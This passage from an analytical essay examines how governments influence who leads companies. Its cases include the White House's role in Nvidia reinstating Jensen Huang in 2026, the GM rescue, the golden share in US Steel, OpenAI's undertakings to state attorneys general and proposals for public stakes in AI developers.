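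Trump and Tan met at the White House on 11 August. Trump then praised Tan and dropped the demand, and Tan kept his job. On 22 August Intel agreed to let the government take about a tenth of the company. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang*, describes the episode as part of a wider pattern in which the administration has bought stakes in companies, obtained vetoes over their decisions and negotiated a share of their export revenue.

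The best evidence that the events at Intel were linked comes from Trump. When he announced the stake, he told reporters that Tan had walked in wanting to keep his job and had ended up giving the United States $10 billion. This shows how Trump saw the exchange, but it does not establish that he made Tan's job depend on the shares. Intel had other reasons to agree, since it was losing money and still waiting for billions of dollars in federal grants. The government could delay those grants, which gave it leverage over Intel regardless of who ran the company.

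The outcome makes the stated reason for the demand harder to believe. If Tan's Chinese investments disqualified him on 7 August, giving the government shares in Intel did not change that. He would still have had to sell the investments or show that Trump had the facts wrong. Trump made and withdrew the accusation on his own authority, without publishing any finding about whether the conflict was real, and Tan afterwards owed his position partly to the president's goodwill.

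### Nvidia's reversal in November 2026

Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that run AI models. It also trains its own models, including the Nemotron language models, the Cosmos models for simulating physical environments and the GR00T models for humanoid robots. The dispute over its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about its chips and national security.

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993. From late 2024 to early 2026 he had an affair with Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company that bought Nvidia's chips. The two are not related. US officials accuse her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. He also had an affair with a senior Nvidia executive, and he did not volunteer either affair to the board. The Justice Department is criminally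 investigating whether Megaspeed broke the export controls meant to keep advanced chips out of China.

On 8 November the board announced an independent investigation, after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. It accepted his resignation on 11 November and disclosed it the next day without giving a reason (The Vanguard USA, *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim*, 2026). Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became the board's first chair.

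Huang soon made it known that he would be honoured to return if the company asked. On 17 November the board replied that it did not intend to reinstate him. That day it also set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security, and two days later California's attorney general subpoenaed the company, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026). Meanwhile, current and former employees, investors and industry figures, including Elon Musk, signed an online petition for Huang's return.

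Trump called Huang twice during these days. In the first call, he asked about Huang's family and said he would be delighted to see him back as chief executive, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. Vice President JD Vance called once. Huang later testified that Vance had offered Nvidia's directors access to the administration, which was willing to assure them that Huang's return posed no security risk (The Straits Times, *As Huang falters before lawmakers, Nvidia board confronts governance test*, 2026).

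Trump, Vance and other senior officials spent the weekend of 21 and 22 November lobbying for Huang. An unnamed person quoted in WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO just days after rejecting* said the White House thought Vance, who once worked in Silicon Valley, had the standing to help directors overcome their reservations. *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) reports that Trump told CNBC he had called into the board's Sunday night meeting, but according to WFTV, he declined to say whether he had.

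The board voted unanimously on Monday 23 November to reinstate Huang. Nvidia announced that the directors were satisfied with his candour after several meetings. It said they had also received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and were therefore confident that his return posed no national security risk. The company did not name the officials and said that its own investigation would continue.

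### Whether the White House changed the board's mind

Trump told CNBC, "I convinced them," and said the board had done what his administration wanted. Huang, who had left the board before the vote, told Nvidia's staff that the directors had decided for themselves. Both men had a reason to say what they did. Trump likes to take credit for a rising market, and Huang would be a weaker chief executive if his staff thought he owed his job to the president. Both accounts could also be true, since directors can decide freely and still be persuaded by something the president told them.

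The order of events favours Trump's version. By 17 November the directors had seen the shares plunge and had heard from Huang, and they still refused. Six days later, after a weekend of calls from the White House, they voted unanimously for him. The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers* reports that they did not consult the company's senior managers, who learned of the plan at the last minute.

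But the financial pressure grew over the same six days. US stocks had one of their worst weeks since 2008, and Nvidia's shares fell, leaving them down nearly half since early October. Osmonbekov reports that Trump told the Wall Street Journal the falling price had helped his case. Lucian Bebchuk, who heads Harvard Law School's corporate governance programme, attributes the pressure on the board to both the share price and the president's support for Huang.

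Employees and industry supporters probably mattered less. At OpenAI in 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave unless Sam Altman returned, which would have left the board little of the company to govern. Nvidia's petitioners asked for Huang back, and employees cheered him in the atrium when he came, but signing a petition requires little commitment. Shareholders never voted on the question, so the directors could only infer their wishes from the share price, which reflected both investors' opinion of Huang and their fears about AI stocks in general.

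Only the government could reassure the board about national security. The board had formed its security committee just days earlier and had not finished its investigation, so it would have struggled to justify rehiring Huang without some official reassurance, however far the shares had fallen. The intervention therefore probably helped cause the reinstatement on 23 November. Without it, the board might still have taken Huang back later if the investigation had cleared him and the shares had stayed low. Board minutes or sworn testimony from directors would show how much weight the board gave each consideration.

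### Why the rise in the share price proves little

Nvidia's shares closed at $165.05 on 23 November, up more than 31% from about $126 the previous Friday but still about 31% below their October record of $239.24. The S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 4.7% the same day.

Patel (2026), who runs a group that works with union pension funds, argues in *Nvidia shows what happens when a board forgets its job* that the shares jumped although nothing about the company's prospects had changed. This goes too far. Investors may reasonably expect Nvidia to earn more under Huang than under anyone else available, in which case his return did change its prospects. The rise is fair evidence that shareholders preferred Huang to the situation of the previous Friday, which was unusually bad. Nvidia then had no permanent chief executive, no succession plan and several open investigations, in the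 middle of a market panic. A respected successor might have brought part of the same relief, so the rise does not measure how much better Huang is than the best alternative.

Some of the gain may also have come from expected government favour. Suppose investors had seen a 50% chance that penalties and lost export licences would cost Nvidia $200 billion. An assurance that removed this risk would add $100 billion to the company's market value, even if Nvidia didn't improve its chips or sell more of them. If Nvidia had deserved the penalties, shareholders would gain because the government had stopped enforcing its own rules.

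Even if the gain reflected Huang's abilities alone, it would be evidence about shareholders' profits and little evidence about the national interest. If smuggled chips help the Chinese military, most of the people harmed own no Nvidia shares, and the share price doesn't reflect their losses. Nvidia lost part of the gain the next day, and by 3 December its shares had fallen by more than a quarter in a month, according to WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing*. Neither the rise nor the later falls prove whether rehiring Huang was right, for the same reasons.

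### Security advice, a recommendation and a promise

That weekend, the White House answered the board's question about security, recommended a person for the job, and reportedly gave an assurance about law enforcement. A government could do any one of these without the others, and the objections to each are different.

Nvidia's directors had good reason to ask about security, because intelligence agencies were far better placed than any company to find out whether Alice Huang worked for China and what she might have learned. An official who shares such findings is informing the board, or at most persuading it. But the answer is useful only if the directors know who examined the evidence and what they concluded. Trump wrote that the government had no reason to believe Huang's return posed a risk, and that the attorney general, Todd Blanche, had confirmed the government had no evidence of unlawful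 conduct by Huang. A lack of such evidence does little to show that his return was safe, because someone can be a security risk without breaking any law, for example by being open to blackmail. Earlier in November, Blanche had said that his department had not reached a conclusion about whether Alice Huang was a spy.

Officials also disagreed among themselves. Curi and colleagues report that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had circulated a memo about the relationship to senior colleagues earlier in the year. Osmonbekov cites a New York Times report that officials had briefed Trump in 2025 on intelligence that the woman was passing information to Beijing, and that he chose not to act. If that is right, Trump was also defending his own earlier decision when he vouched for Huang. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, has asked which officials gave the board its assurance, and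 their identities matter much more than their seniority.

The president's recommendation of Huang was different. Anyone may tell a board whom to hire, and a president might know something useful about an executive he has worked closely with. But Nvidia needs the administration's permission to sell advanced chips to China, so the president could hurt the company even if his recommendation was friendly. That power alone did not make the recommendation coercive. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had publicly urged the board to find a new chief executive from outside, and he softened his position only on the Sunday before the vote. Directors who hear opposite recommendations from two officials have an obvious motive to follow the more powerful one, whatever the merits.

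The assurance about enforcement is the hardest to defend. According to Osmonbekov, who draws on the Wall Street Journal, Trump said he had told the board that his administration would not punish Nvidia for possible violations of export controls or securities laws if it rehired Huang. The assurance may have been innocent. The directors may have feared that officials would treat the rehiring itself as an offence, and Trump may have meant only that it would not count against the company, an assurance any company is entitled to.

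Taken literally, though, Trump's words were a proposal to overlook possible violations in exchange for a particular chief executive. Under Nozick's test, this would be an offer, because a company has no right to escape penalties it deserves and so would lose nothing it was owed by refusing. It would still wrong the public, whom export controls are supposed to protect, and competitors that had spent money to comply. It would become a threat if the directors understood that refusing would bring harsher penalties than the evidence justified. A board under investigation could easily have heard it that way, whether or not he intended it.

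Trump could not make such a promise for Congress, the states or a later administration. He could make it more credibly than earlier presidents because, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump’s Nvidia intervention raises questions about corporate impunity*, the Supreme Court gave him sweeping new authority over independent agencies in 2026. One of them, the Securities and Exchange Commission, is investigating Nvidia's accounting and disclosures. On 24 November Blanche called Nvidia a good corporate citizen and replied "For what?" when reporters asked about investigating Huang over the affair.

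Such remarks are consistent with the administration keeping a promise, but equally with prosecutors having no evidence against Huang. The Commerce Department did act against Megaspeed, adding it on the day of the reinstatement to a list of companies to which American firms can rarely get a licence to export. This does not contradict the reported assurance, which covered Nvidia but not its customers.

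### The administration's reasons

The main reason was economic. Allies told Trump that Huang was "too big to fail", and Trump conceded that the market's fall had probably influenced his thinking. He had privately told advisers that the performance of AI companies could determine the course of the economy during his last two years in office. When a CNBC host asked why a president should involve himself in a company's governance, Trump answered that he was doing it for the country and that America had to protect its geniuses.

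Allies also appealed to his distrust of the intelligence services by presenting Huang as the victim of hostile insiders. A senior official made the more substantial point that the intelligence never established that Huang was compromised or had knowingly broken the law. A person close to Vance said keeping Huang was the best option for national security.

The economic worry was reasonable because Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI chips and invests in many of the companies that buy them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so a collapse could spread widely. But if losing one person can endanger the economy, bringing back a 63-year-old who has no successor only postpones the danger. Officials could have asked the board for a succession plan, which would have protected the economy without dictating who ran the company. Nvidia also didn't need public money, unlike General Motors in 2009, when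 the Obama administration made the chief executive's departure a condition of further aid.

Trump and Vance also backed Huang because, according to Curi and colleagues, they saw him as a champion of open models, which anyone can download and modify, against the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had been warning the administration that Nvidia's chips were powering Chinese open models. An administration that backs a chief executive partly for his views on this question is taking sides in a dispute between companies by influencing who leads one of them. The administration could have pursued the same aim openly, for example by funding open models or changing export rules, and left Nvidia's board to choose the chief executive.

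### The president's shares in Nvidia

Trump stood to gain personally from the reinstatement. His investment accounts bought between $152,004 and $380,000 of Nvidia stock in September, according to the financial disclosures that Osmonbekov cites. Federal conflict-of-interest law bars most executive-branch officials from acting on matters that affect their own investments, but it does not cover the president.

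A 31% rise on $380,000 of shares is worth about $118,000, which is unlikely to have been the deciding factor for a billionaire who had strong political reasons to want a market recovery. Warren told the Senate that Trump apparently still owned tens of millions of dollars of the stock, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). The gain on holdings of that size would be millions of dollars, but the September purchases do not confirm her figure. Either way, a director who relied on the president's word about security was trusting someone who would profit if Huang returned.

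Warren called the affair a corruption scandal as well as a security scandal. She listed a $1 million donation by Huang to Trump's inauguration, another $1 million to dine with Trump and a $25 million pledge by Nvidia towards the White House ballroom. Huang testified that he did not think Trump expected anything in return for helping him, and that he had not known Trump held Nvidia shares. Donations of this kind are legal, and Warren did not show that any of them bought the president's help. A board's critics could still reasonably ask whether Trump would have helped a chief executive in the same way if that executive had given nothing.

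### The congressional hearings

On 1 December Huang spent hours in a closed session with leaders of two House committees. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, afterward accused him of "willful blindness" and complained that he kept saying he did not recall or did not know. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, appeared the next day. Lawmakers said Teter contradicted Huang and left them doubting the company's compliance with export law, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

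The Senate Banking Committee held the public hearing on 3 December. Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, and said that the supply chain was too complex for any company to stop this alone. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He also said that the government had never given him a defensive briefing, a warning to someone whom a foreign intelligence service may be targeting. If officials did know about Alice Huang in 2025, they told neither him nor his board for over a year, and then asked the board to rely on their judgement about her.

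Republicans were as hard on Huang as Democrats were. Tim Scott of South Carolina, the committee's chair, told him that he could join the clean-up crew or the cover-up crew. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska told him, "I don't believe a single word that you say," and proposed subpoenas for Nvidia's directors. Republicans mostly criticized Huang's conduct, his credibility and the board. Democrats also attacked Trump's part in the reinstatement. Chuck Schumer, who will lead the Senate majority from January, promised to investigate wrongdoing by the administration.

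Senators also put pressure on a company when they question its chief executive's fitness, and the ones who questioned Huang can change the export laws on which Nvidia's business depends. But they did so in public, with both parties present and a witness under oath who could answer them. Nvidia's shareholders can read what the senators said, but they still do not know exactly what Trump and Vance told the directors.

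On 4 December Trump said he had seen nothing at the hearing that should make Huang leave, and that he wanted the hearings to end so Huang could get back to work. He also said he had told Republicans to do what they wanted. His economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, said the decision rested with the board, which seems to conflict with Trump's claim on 23 November that he had made up the board's mind. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department approves Nvidia's exports, has agreed to testify in public on 17 December. The committee voted on 3 December to subpoena him if he fails to appear.

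### The board's independence

Scholars of corporate governance have judged the directors harshly. John Coffee of Columbia Law School said that the board seemed to be run "out of the hip pocket of the White House". His colleague Jeffrey Gordon thought the directors should resign. Ann Lipton of the University of Colorado saw the episode as another case of an administration interfering directly in corporate management. Bebchuk found the board's explanation weak because Huang had not been candid about his affairs and the directors did not say what had since convinced them that he was being candid.

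In their defence, the directors owed their duty to a company whose shares had lost nearly half their value, the government had told them that Huang was safe to rehire, and courts seldom second-guess an honest and informed business decision. But the directors may not have been well informed, because they rehired him before their own investigators had reported. CNA's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces mounting legal, investor risks* quotes the law professor Anat Alon-Beck on a related duty under Delaware law, which expects directors to set up and oversee systems for monitoring the legal risks most central to the business. At Nvidia, these would include export controls. A shareholder might find it easier to show that the board neglected this duty for years than that it was wrong to yield to the president in November.

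Nvidia's board was weak well before Trump became involved. Until Huang's resignation, it was one of only two boards in the S&P 500 without a full-time chair, and it had never identified a successor to him. Huang, who has had as many as 60 people reporting to him, says he does not believe in succession planning. In AsiaOne's *Nvidia faces only more scrutiny after CEO Jensen Huang's bruising week* (2026), Dan Ye, a lecturer at Johns Hopkins University, says that Huang returned partly because nobody could replace him, and that he would not groom a successor either if he were Huang. A board with a credible candidate ready could have told the White House that the company was in good hands, but Nvidia's directors had an interim chief executive who was also running the finance department, so they had little to say to either the market or the president.

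The directors' freedom has shrunk further since. On 23 November the board announced that a new chief compliance officer would report to a committee of directors, but it later made the officer answer partly to Huang. Directors who let Huang go could also be vulnerable if he retaliates, according to a person familiar with the company's leadership. John Busenbark, a business professor at Notre Dame, thinks the board will most likely dismiss Huang after all, though that would reverse a decision it had only just made. Bill Birmingham, an investment researcher, expects the board to do nothing until it has the findings of its own investigation.

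Nvidia's shareholders next elect directors in June 2027. Erick Russell, Connecticut's treasurer, helps decide how the state's pension funds will vote, and he says that to win those votes, the directors must show him they are exercising independent judgement. He too is a public official trying to influence the leadership of a private company, but he is using the votes that come with the funds' shares, and he has stated his condition publicly.

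## State power through rescue, ownership and approval of deals

A state can also acquire formal rights over a company's leaders by lending to the company when it would otherwise fail, attaching conditions to a deal that needs state approval, or buying some or all of the shares. Contracts and statutes usually set out these rights, so outsiders can compare what officials were allowed to do with what they did.

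### The rescue of General Motors

By December 2008 the carmaker General Motors (GM) could no longer borrow enough to pay for its daily operations, and a rescue bill had failed in the Senate. The Bush administration then lent GM $13.4 billion from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a fund Congress had created that October mainly to steady the financial system. The loan agreement required GM to submit a restructuring plan for approval by a "President's Designee", TARP's special inspector general told Congress (Romero (2012), in *Written Testimony of the Honorable Christy Romero*). After Barack Obama took office, a group of Treasury officials called the Auto Team did this work.

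In March 2009 administration officials asked Rick Wagoner, GM's chief executive since 2000, to "step aside". Wagoner told staff about the request in his departing message, *GM Message from Rick Wagoner* (2009). GM's president, Fritz Henderson, succeeded him. A 2013 audit by SIGTARP, the inspector general's office, called Henderson "Treasury's choice". Henderson told the auditors that the change had sent a message to GM's executives. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he also said that GM's directors felt the Treasury had usurped their authority to choose the chief executive. This is Henderson's account of the directors' feelings, but he had little reason to exaggerate their resentment of a decision that got him promoted.

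The Treasury had power over who ran GM because it was the company's only lender. No statute let it dismiss a carmaker's chief executive. GM had no right to more public money, so by the baseline test the officials were bargaining rather than coercing, even though GM would have collapsed without the loans.

GM filed for bankruptcy on 1 June, and a new company took over its business in July. The Treasury held 61% of the new GM, according to GAO (2009), the audit agency of Congress. The Treasury also chose the first directors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* (2014), and The Washington Times (2009) reported that the government had picked the chairman, Ed Whitacre. In December those directors fired Henderson, who had been chief executive for eight months (The Royal Gazette's *GM board fires CEO Henderson*). A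 White House spokesman said the board had decided alone (What Car?'s *GM's boss to step down*). If that is true, directors can gain some independence from the officials who appoint them, since this board removed a chief executive the government had also selected.

GM recovered, making a record profit of $7.6 billion in 2011, and its shares rose 42% in 2013. The rescue cost taxpayers $11.2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Taxpayers’ bill for GM bailout* (2014), or about 22% of the $50.2 billion GM received. But in *An Update on TARP Support for the Domestic Automotive Industry* (2011), the Congressional Oversight Panel could not tell how much of the improvement came from the government's intervention and how much from the wider economic recovery. The effect of removing Wagoner is even harder to isolate, because bankruptcy cut GM's debts and labour costs within months of his departure.

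Owning shares in GM did not lead the US government to discover a deadly fault in the company's cars. In early 2014 GM recalled 2.59 million cars whose ignition switches might fail, a defect linked to at least 13 deaths. Some GM employees had known about the problem for years, including the four and a half years when the Treasury held shares. A government that bought shares in an AI developer to improve safety would also need access to the developer's engineers and test results, which shares alone don't provide.

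The Auto Team's decisions were hard to trace afterwards. During the restructuring, GM agreed to top up the pensions of about 28,500 unionised workers at Delphi, its former parts division, but not those of about 20,200 salaried staff. At a House hearing, Republicans accused the administration of rewarding a political ally, and Democrats answered that GM had guaranteed the union pensions by contract in 1999, when the salaried plan was fully funded (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Oversight of the SIGTARP Report on Treasury's Role in the Delphi Pension*, 2013). According to CNNMoney (2013), the Treasury said it had acted for "sound commercial reasons" and that some officials had complained of being misquoted in SIGTARP's audit.

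The commercial explanation is plausible, since the union could have prolonged a bankruptcy that GM might not have survived. But the Treasury had also called its role advisory, which Romero testified was inconsistent with its rights under the loan agreement and as the buyer of GM. Three former members of the Auto Team at first refused to be interviewed, and she had no power to compel them. Officials had settled many questions in meetings and telephone calls, so documents could not replace the interviews. Four years after the decision, members of Congress were still arguing about who had made it.

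The government went further with the insurer American International Group (AIG) in September 2008. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion and demanded almost 80% of its equity, and the treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, replaced its chief executive, who had been in the job for three months. Three trustees held the government's shares to keep officials at some distance from the company. In *Starr International v. United States* (2015), a federal judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal authority to take the equity, but he awarded the shareholders nothing because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court then threw out the claim because it belonged to the company, not its shareholders. AIG's board had already declined to sue. The law on rescues has the same weakness as the law on informal pressure, because the company with the right to sue is often the one that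 gave in to the government.

### The golden share in US Steel

Under the Defense Production Act, a president can block a foreign company's purchase of an American one if it threatens national security, and courts have very little power to review the decision. President Biden used this power in January 2025 to stop Japan's Nippon Steel from buying US Steel. President Trump reopened the case. According to Spotlight PA (2025), the risk of a permanent block led Nippon to promise more investment and offer the government a golden share. Trump approved the purchase on 13 June 2025.

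The share gives the president several rights over the board and the company's decisions:

- He appoints one independent director and can remove that director, according to Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm.
- He can veto the choice of the other two independent directors, according to MarketBeat.
- The company needs his written consent, or that of an official he designates, to move its headquarters, change its name, reincorporate abroad, transfer production or jobs overseas, or close factories.
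- It also needs consent to reduce or delay the investment Nippon promised, which includes $11 billion by 2028.

S&P Global reports that the chief executive and a majority of the directors must also be US citizens. This rule limits who can lead the company, but it is published, so any candidate can check it in advance.

Trump exaggerated when he said that the share gave him "total control" (quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Says US Government Will Get ‘Golden Share’ in US Steel*, 2025). AIST's *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors* (2025) lists seven directors, so the others can easily outvote the president's appointee, and the share includes no right to hire or dismiss the chief executive. But the vetoes give the president more power than the board seat suggests. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the commerce secretary reportedly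 warned that Trump would use his veto. A veto, like a threat, can work without being used, but here the company could check whether the president really had the power.

Some of the vetoes have little to do with national security. A change of name seems unlikely to endanger the country, but keeping US Steel's name and its headquarters in Pittsburgh appealed to voters in Pennsylvania, a closely contested state. Whether Nippon was coerced depends on whether the purchase threatened national security. If it did, Nippon had no right to approval and the conditions were part of a bargain. If it didn't, Trump used a security power to obtain things the company was entitled to refuse.

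In November 2025, Trump gave the board seat to David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, and let William Kimmitt, an under secretary in the same department, exercise the consent rights (Trump 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). Shapiro is independent of Nippon, but he depends on the president to keep his seat, because both men hold their roles only while they work for the government and Trump can withdraw them sooner.

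The company's charter names Trump personally. When he leaves office, the consent rights pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments, according to S&P Global. But a White House official told CNBC that later presidents could take over the veto themselves, Newsio (2025) reports. The difference may matter little in practice, because a president can dismiss the secretaries who run both departments.

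A president could seek similar rights over an AI developer if a foreign investor tried to buy control of it, but this law applies only to deals with a foreign buyer.

### OpenAI's undertakings to Delaware and California

State attorneys general had a different kind of power over OpenAI, because a charity controls it. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities incorporated there, and OpenAI's mission is to benefit "all of humanity". She can go to court if a charity's directors neglect its purpose or let others acquire its assets for less than they are worth.

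OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have ended its nonprofit's control over the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and financial advisers. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In October 2025, both agreed not to oppose the new version in return for commitments on safety and oversight (Cozen O'Connor's *CA And DE AGs Secure Safety And Oversight Commitments* (2025)).

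The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the Delaware commitments. They preserve the OpenAI Foundation's power over the company's board and let the Foundation's safety committee halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a director of the company. Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who did not sit on the company's board.

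Another commitment requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. This could help them resist a government as well as investors. If an official threatened to cancel a contract unless OpenAI removed a safeguard, the directors could not properly justify giving in by pointing to the revenue they would otherwise lose, as an ordinary board could. They could still argue that losing the contract would harm the mission.

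The attorneys general obtained no board seat and no right to approve a chief executive, and neither state made its consent depend on whether Sam Altman stayed. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance, which gives Jennings time to object or sue before a change takes effect. She and Bonta can also go to court if the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit betray the nonprofit's purpose. The states therefore influenced who has the power to choose OpenAI's leaders but left the choice to the Foundation.

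Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because, he says, it has never imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit's board did try when it fired Altman in November 2023, but his return within a week supports Weissman's broader point. Employees and investors brought about that reversal, and the new rules would not have prevented it. The commitment on separate directors is also modest, since everyone else on the Foundation's board can also sit on the company's board and so supervise their own decisions.

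Jennings published the conditions she obtained, so a later attorney general, a journalist or a court can check whether OpenAI has met them. Her method would be hard to apply to the other four developers, because no charity controls them.

### The government's shares in Intel

In August 2025, the federal government bought 9.9% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, paying $20.47 a share for 433.3 million shares. It had already awarded most of that money to Intel as grants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. It can buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories.

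Intel's announcement of the deal described the stake as passive. The government has no board seat and no special right to information. It also agreed to vote with Intel's board on questions put to shareholders, with limited exceptions. This agreement protects Intel's directors from other shareholders but doesn't let the government choose them. If every share is voted and 10% are always voted with the board, opponents need more than half of all votes from the remaining 90%, or about 56% of those shares instead of a bare majority.

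A shareholder without a board seat can normally vote against directors, propose resolutions, ask for private meetings, or threaten to sell. Large investment funds do all of these. At Intel, the government signed away most of its right to vote against directors, but unlike any fund, it can grant or refuse export licences, set tariffs and award contracts.

Chrysler, the other carmaker that the Treasury rescued in 2009, shows that a stake of this size gives a government little control by itself. The Treasury held just under 10% of Chrysler, almost the same as its later share of Intel, and the Congressional Oversight Panel found that this gave it very little say over when the company would sell shares to the public. The Treasury had adopted a "hands off" policy towards the carmakers in which it held shares, and said it would not have stepped in even if one of them had announced an entirely unrealistic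 business plan. The panel thought this policy might have reassured investors but might also have kept the Treasury from pursuing options that would have helped the public.

The Trump administration has taken the opposite approach with Intel. Trump and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly pressed Apple's chief executive to have Intel make some of Apple's chips while Apple wanted an exemption from tariffs. Apple received the exemption, and ten months later Trump took credit for what he called a deal between the two companies. The Cato Institute, which opposes government stakes in companies on principle, cites this as an example of a president recruiting customers for a company the government partly owns. The evidence does not show that Apple would have refused without this pressure. But if the account is right, the government used its powers over another company to help Intel,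 and Intel's directors have reason to stay on good terms with a shareholder that can do this.

Congress is considering a limit on formal rights of this kind. Section 1051 of the Senate's defence authorisation bill would allow a Pentagon investment office, the Office of Strategic Capital, to buy shares in companies that supply critical minerals and similar materials. It would bar the office's director from obtaining a board seat or other voting representation, so the office could not help choose a supplier's chief executive through the board. The ban would not cover the Commerce Department's stake in Intel or prevent informal contact with directors. Cato points out that Trump did not need a seat on Nvidia's board to speak to its directors by telephone.

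A ban on government board seats could make the government's influence harder to see. A director appointed by the government owes legal duties to the company, and the minutes record how the board voted, whereas an official who telephones the chair has no such duties and may leave no record. The ban would work better if the law also required officials to disclose their contacts with the directors of companies in which the government owns shares.

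### Proposals for public stakes in AI developers

In early June 2026, Trump confirmed that his administration was discussing public stakes in leading AI developers. He described a "concept" in which "pieces could be given to the American public" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). OpenAI's executives had discussed the idea with the White House for more than a year. The company had also proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI developers and companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to American households.

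That same week Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed that the government take a 50% stake in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on some of the economics.

By July OpenAI had reportedly suggested giving the government 5% of the company, worth $42.6 billion at its valuation of $852 billion. Other developers might also hand over 5%, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). The talks were still at an early stage, and the plan may need an act of Congress. It was also unclear whether officials would ask for a golden share like the one in US Steel.

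Owning 5% or 50% of OpenAI or Anthropic would not necessarily give the government power over its leaders, because ordinary shares in either company do not carry control of the board. The government would also have to obtain special voting rights or persuade Congress to override the companies' governance arrangements.

Shares without votes would still give the government an interest in the companies' profits. The United States has about 134 million households, so a 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth roughly $320 per household. If a fund paid out 4% a year, each household would receive about $13, so little that most voters wouldn't notice a drop if a regulator delayed a profitable model. At mid-2026 valuations, half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would be worth about $6,800 per household and pay about $270 a year. A politician who slowed those companies down would be cutting a payment that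 voters had come to expect.

Even a small stake can be harmful. OpenAI itself approached the administration, and a company that gives the state $42.6 billion may hope for favourable treatment in return. A rule that all large developers contribute on the same terms would reduce that worry, because none could use its gift to gain an advantage over the others.

### Full public ownership

The state could go furthest by owning an AI developer outright and appointing its board. Altman has said that a government project might have been a better way to build advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would eventually take charge of a national project, partly because private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies. He expected the developers to work for the government much as large defence contractors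 do, rather than to be seized outright.

An American president could not take over a developer without authority from Congress. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman needed that authority to seize steel mills during the Korean War. The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March 2026, and Anthropic was worth more than $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November. Buying both could cost nearly $3 trillion, more than half of what the federal government collects in a year.

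Supporters of state ownership can argue that it would make a developer answer to officials whom voters can dismiss. At Meta, by contrast, nobody can vote out Mark Zuckerberg while he holds most of the votes. A state-owned developer would also have no shareholders pressing it to release a product early.

But voters choose a president on the economy, taxes, abortion and much else, so they could rarely use that vote to reject the head of an AI project. People in other countries, who might suffer just as much from an accident, would have no vote. Secrecy would make the problem worse. SIGTARP struggled to reconstruct how a handful of officials had dealt with car workers' pensions, and a national AI project would classify much more of its work.

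The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity company, shows what a president can do with full ownership. Its board chooses the chief executive, but the president appoints the directors and can dismiss them. In August 2020 Trump removed the chairman and another director because the company was replacing some technology staff with contractors who used foreign workers. He also told the board to find a new chief executive. Within days the company dropped the plan, and the chief executive kept his job. The episode closely resembles Trump's demand five years later that Lip-Bu Tan resign as Intel's chief executive, except that at the Tennessee Valley Authority he had a clear legal right to dismiss directors who refused.

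That right would matter most when a government wants something that a developer's leaders consider dangerous. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and sue the government because it was a separate company. The government would probably replace the head of a state-owned developer who refused the same terms. Public ownership would therefore make the developer's leaders more accountable to the president, but it wouldn't necessarily make the president more accountable for how he or she uses AI.

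Congress could try to prevent this by giving the directors fixed terms and allowing their removal only for misconduct. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision on independent agencies makes it doubtful that this protection would survive a court challenge. Congress could more safely require the project to publish its safety tests, admit outside auditors and report to committee members from both parties. It could impose the same duties on private developers without buying them.

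## Party and state influence over company leaders in China

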